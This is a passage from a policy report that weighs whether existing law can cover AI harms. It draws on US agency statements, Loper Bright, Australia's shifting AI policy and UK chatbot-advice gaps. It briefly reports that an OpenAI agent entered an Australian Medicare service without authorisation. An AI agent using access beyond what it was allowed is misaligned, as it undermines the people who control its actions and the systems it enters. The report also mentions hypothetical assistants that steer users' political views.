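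If Congress displaced the state therapy bans without giving a federal agency similar authority, it would reopen the gap those states meant to close. No federal agency licenses therapists, and the FTC can pursue an app for falsely claiming a licence but not for lacking one.

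## Is existing law enough? The argument step by step

Some officials think legislatures don't need new laws like these, because regulators can deal with AI under the laws they already have. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harmful conduct is already unlawful.
2. Some public body can enforce that law against the company responsible.
3. It can act soon enough, and with a heavy enough sanction, to change what companies do.
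4. Applying old statutes to AI is as legitimate and predictable as passing new ones.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. This can vary by field, so a government may be right to rely on existing law for hiring software but not for companion apps.

### Officials who relied on existing law

In April 2023 the heads of the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division pledged to apply the laws they already enforced to AI. Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* said that their powers covered automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The CFPB, for example, had told lenders that they could not excuse breaking credit law by saying their technology was too complex, opaque or new. The statement had no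 legal force. In *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale said it broke no new ground and read it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. A year later nine agencies made a similar pledge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nine agencies pledge to police AI violations of existing law*.

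The agencies claimed only that AI has no exemption from existing law. That claim is hard to dispute, but it is weaker than the four premises. A law can apply to AI as it applies to everything else and still leave a gap. For example, the Online Safety Act has no exemption for AI, yet its duties on illegal content do not cover a picture that only one Grok user sees.

The joint statement was not binding, so its pledge depended on officials who wanted to keep it, and no one had to repeal it. A January 2025 executive order required agencies to review their actions under the previous president's AI order (DiResta, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, 2026). The review that led the FTC to cancel the Rytr order covered more than a dozen past orders and injunctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025). Rohit Chopra,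 who signed the joint statement as director of the CFPB, has since made the same argument about California's licensing rules.

The current FTC also applies old law to AI, but for its own purposes. Its 2026 policy statement on AI bias rests on the 1938 ban on deception. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls the FTC's theory of regulating AI models "fairly aggressive".

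Australia made reliance on existing law a national policy. Under the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), established laws "remain the foundation" and each regulator is responsible for AI harms in its own field. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) describes this as a major reversal, because the government had been planning mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. The Treasury's review of consumer law supported the new policy. The government still did not claim that the law needed no changes, and it was considering further restrictions on nudify apps.

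The policy lasted less than a year in that form. In July 2026, ministers promised in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* to legislate a "digital duty of care" for AI companies. The same month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with a bill due in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. On 10 November he announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government no longer argues that existing law is enough, though Australia still relies on it because none of these measures is in force.

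The November announcement followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government service for Medicare statistics without authorisation. OpenAI told the government months later.

### Whether the conduct is already unlawful

Most of the worst conduct described in this report was illegal before AI companies made it easier. The Grok images are one example. AI-generated child abuse material in Australia is another, although critics writing in Startup Daily complained that existing laws were failing its victims.

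The premise is weaker for offences that depend on a person's state of mind. A person who knowingly broke into the Medicare service would commit a crime, but here an AI agent broke in, and possibly nobody at OpenAI wanted it to. A government review of the incident raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The reviewers presumably doubted that existing offences would apply to the developer.

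Defenders of existing law can reply that civil law often doesn't require intent, since a company can be negligent or mislead customers by accident. They can add that the law deliberately leaves some harms legal. A friend who gives bad advice about grief commits no offence, and it isn't obvious that the law should treat the widower's companion app differently. The premise holds for discrimination, fraud and sexual images, but is doubtful for advice, emotional dependence and the unplanned acts of AI agents.

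### Whether a public body can act against the company

Even when an act is unlawful, a regulator can do little about it without power over the company responsible. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok app, and the NCUA cannot examine companies that sell lending models to credit unions.

The usual reply is that another body can step in, as the ICO did over Grok. Sir Jeremy Wright instead told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that the Online Safety Act allowed more action than Ofcom was "prepared to take". He was the minister responsible when the government drew up its plans for the Act, and he admitted that he was not its most impartial observer.

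Wright's criticism may well be right about social networks, but it doesn't help with the Grok app, where ministers share Ofcom's reading of the law. Whether another regulator can step in is also a matter of luck. The ICO had power over the Grok images because they showed real people, but no federal regulator has a clear power to ask the lending model's maker why the model rejects the self-employed. So this premise fails in some fields, however hard regulators try.

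### Whether enforcement is quick and heavy enough

Ofcom's investigation of X has lasted almost eleven months without a provisional decision, and Clearview has been contesting its British fine since 2022. *AI regulation in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, finds that the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom have mostly issued guidance and avoided enforcement, while other regulators lack money and expertise. That description fits the FCA, which has responded to chatbot advice by asking for disclaimers, but it is unfair to Ofcom, which has opened cases against X and Novi.

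New statutes are slow too, as the wait for rules under section 216A shows. Even a statute in force may change little at first. The chair of the Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child-safety duties began. Lorna Woods told the same hearing that introducing something entirely new would discourage companies from complying with the present rules and cause further delay.

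Woods's warning is a good reason not to replace a working statute, but a weaker reason not to add a duty that existing law lacks, such as a duty to report incidents. Even a regulator that can impose large fines cannot respond quickly to an incident it learns about months later. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* that OpenAI's disclosure had been inadequate in both timing and method, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

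### *Loper Bright* and the limits of old statutes

An agency that applies an old statute to AI has to interpret words that Congress wrote for something else. Until 2024, US federal courts often deferred to the agency's interpretation under a 1984 ruling, *Chevron*. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the point. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read it differently.

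The case that ended this rule began when fishing companies challenged a federal regulation that made them pay for observers on their boats. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. If Congress has left a decision to an agency's discretion, the court only checks that the agency stays within its limits and decides reasonably. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* still stand.

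Suppose the FDA declared a general-purpose chatbot to be a medical device and the developer sued. Under *Chevron*, the FDA might have won by showing that its reading of "device" was permissible. Now it would have to convince the judge that its reading was the best one. Its 2024 view that foundation models are not generally intended as devices could count against it, because courts give less weight to an agency's reading when the agency has changed its position.

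*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. Judges agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%, compared with more than 70% in studies of cases under *Chevron*. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which judges found that Congress had given the agency discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which judges found the statute's wording unambiguous. Cases that reach court are not a random sample, and agencies may now avoid defending readings they expect judges to reject. Even so, the 16 wins support passing new statutes, because a legislature can write that discretion into the law.

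*Loper Bright* binds federal courts reviewing federal agencies. It does not govern how Kentucky's courts read Kentucky's consumer law, and British courts were already deciding for themselves what statutes mean.

Businesses also object that old laws give too little warning. The US Constitution requires the government to give people fair notice of what a law forbids before punishing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted the FTC to identify in advance the practices it was likely to challenge as unfair competition. The objection is stronger against new legal theories than against familiar ones. *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position On Unfairness*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, welcomed the case against DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" but criticised the theory of unfairness in the same series of cases.

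The best answer to the fair-notice objection is that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, so most companies receive an order before they face a penalty. But this makes the third premise harder to defend, because an order without a fine gives companies little reason to avoid a first breach.

Guidance can supply the warning, but without the public debate that a bill receives. TechFreedom, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, raised this concern about the FTC's statement on AI bias. Its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) urged the agency to take public comment first.

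The journal article *Stay Inside the Lines* suggests that, after *Loper Bright*, the meaning of an old statute may change less abruptly following a presidential election, since judges settle it. But the ruling does not make an agency use its powers, so the FTC could still have abandoned the Rytr order.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for new powers

The best-developed British case against relying on existing law comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that studies data and AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), it proposed 18 changes to the government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators. In December 2025 it published a legal analysis by the law firm AWO of "advanced AI assistants", chatbots that take on roles such as therapist, lawyer or companion. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*,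 describes its four scenarios:

- A wellbeing assistant misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse.
- A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are bad for its user.
- An assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims.
- A companion gradually moves a user towards intolerant political views.

MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports that the analysis found "no meaningful protection" in the law of England and Wales. One reason is that the stronger rules apply only above a threshold. An assistant sold for "emotional support", for example, probably isn't a medical device and so falls outside the device rules. Another reason is that evidence is hard to get. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an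 account of why the assistant gave a particular answer. A user who sues for negligence must also show that the developer fell below a standard of care that no court has yet defined for such products.

Later developments have changed little. The CMA's March 2026 guidance on AI agents could help with the assistant that shops badly. Section 216A covers illegal content and crime, so it probably wouldn't help in any of the four scenarios. In 2026 the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, published research on standards for legal AI tools. Almost all the standards were designed for something else or had no enforcement mechanism, according to New Law Journal's *Regulator finds gaps in AI safeguards*.

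### Two weak points in the case for new powers

A gap in one statute doesn't necessarily leave people without a remedy, though advocates of new powers sometimes argue as if it did. The Institute avoids the simplest form of this mistake because its analysis also covers data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law, as the law firm Wiggin notes. But its conclusions are lawyers' predictions about hypothetical cases, and a real claimant might do better. For example, the legal centre in the third scenario would normally owe its clients a duty of care, so a tenant misled by its assistant might be able to sue the centre. The claim of "no meaningful protection" is most convincing for the political companion, because changing someone's opinions is rarely unlawful, whoever does it.

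The other weak point is the assumption that new rules would do more good than harm for people who have no professional to turn to. About 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem get no professional help, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK's AI legal tools face a standards vacuum, regulator finds*. Without a chatbot, these people would often have no help at all.

Suppose 100 tenants without a lawyer each ask a chatbot about a £900 deposit. Sixty recover money they would otherwise have given up, but wrong answers cause ten others to lose deposits they would have recovered. Banning such answers would save the ten £9,000 and cost the sixty £54,000. Making the developer compensate the ten would preserve most of the benefit, but it would cost the developer £90 for every tenant who asked, and the developer might block such answers to avoid paying. If only one tenant lost a deposit,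 the cost would be £9 per tenant.

Whether new rules are worth having therefore depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and which rule the legislature chooses. The public seems to want both cheap help and protection. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* describes a survey of 1,000 adults in which 64% expected AI to make legal services more affordable. Respondents also named redress for harm among five protections they would not trade away. But insisting on protection is easier in a survey than when the alternative is no help at all.

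### Where the two sides really differ

Almost nobody on either side thinks AI is exempt from the law, and few deny that the law has gaps. The two sides disagree partly about powers no regulator has tested. If the FCA prosecuted a developer over an answer like the one about the pension and won, the case for a new power over chatbot advice would be much weaker. If it lost, ministers would have to choose between changing the Order and leaving savers unprotected. The legal advice the Mills Review recommended would be a cheaper first step than a prosecution.

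They also disagree about which harms the law should cover, a question of values as well as evidence. Reports of delusions and emotional dependence show that these harms happen, but not how common they are or how many of the users would have been as ill without a chatbot. Good figures on both would help in judging whether the benefits of a general duty of care would outweigh its burdens.

Some of the dispute about speed may end soon. Ofcom has promised an update on X before the end of 2026, and Britain's regulations and Australia's bill are due in 2027. A large fine for X before either arrives would strengthen the argument for using existing powers more aggressively.

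The effect of new rules on cheap help is the easiest of these questions to study. Illinois has banned AI therapy but many other states have not, so researchers could compare people who lost access to Ash with similar users elsewhere. The ban will have helped those who found a therapist, but not those who turned to a general-purpose chatbot or stopped looking for help.
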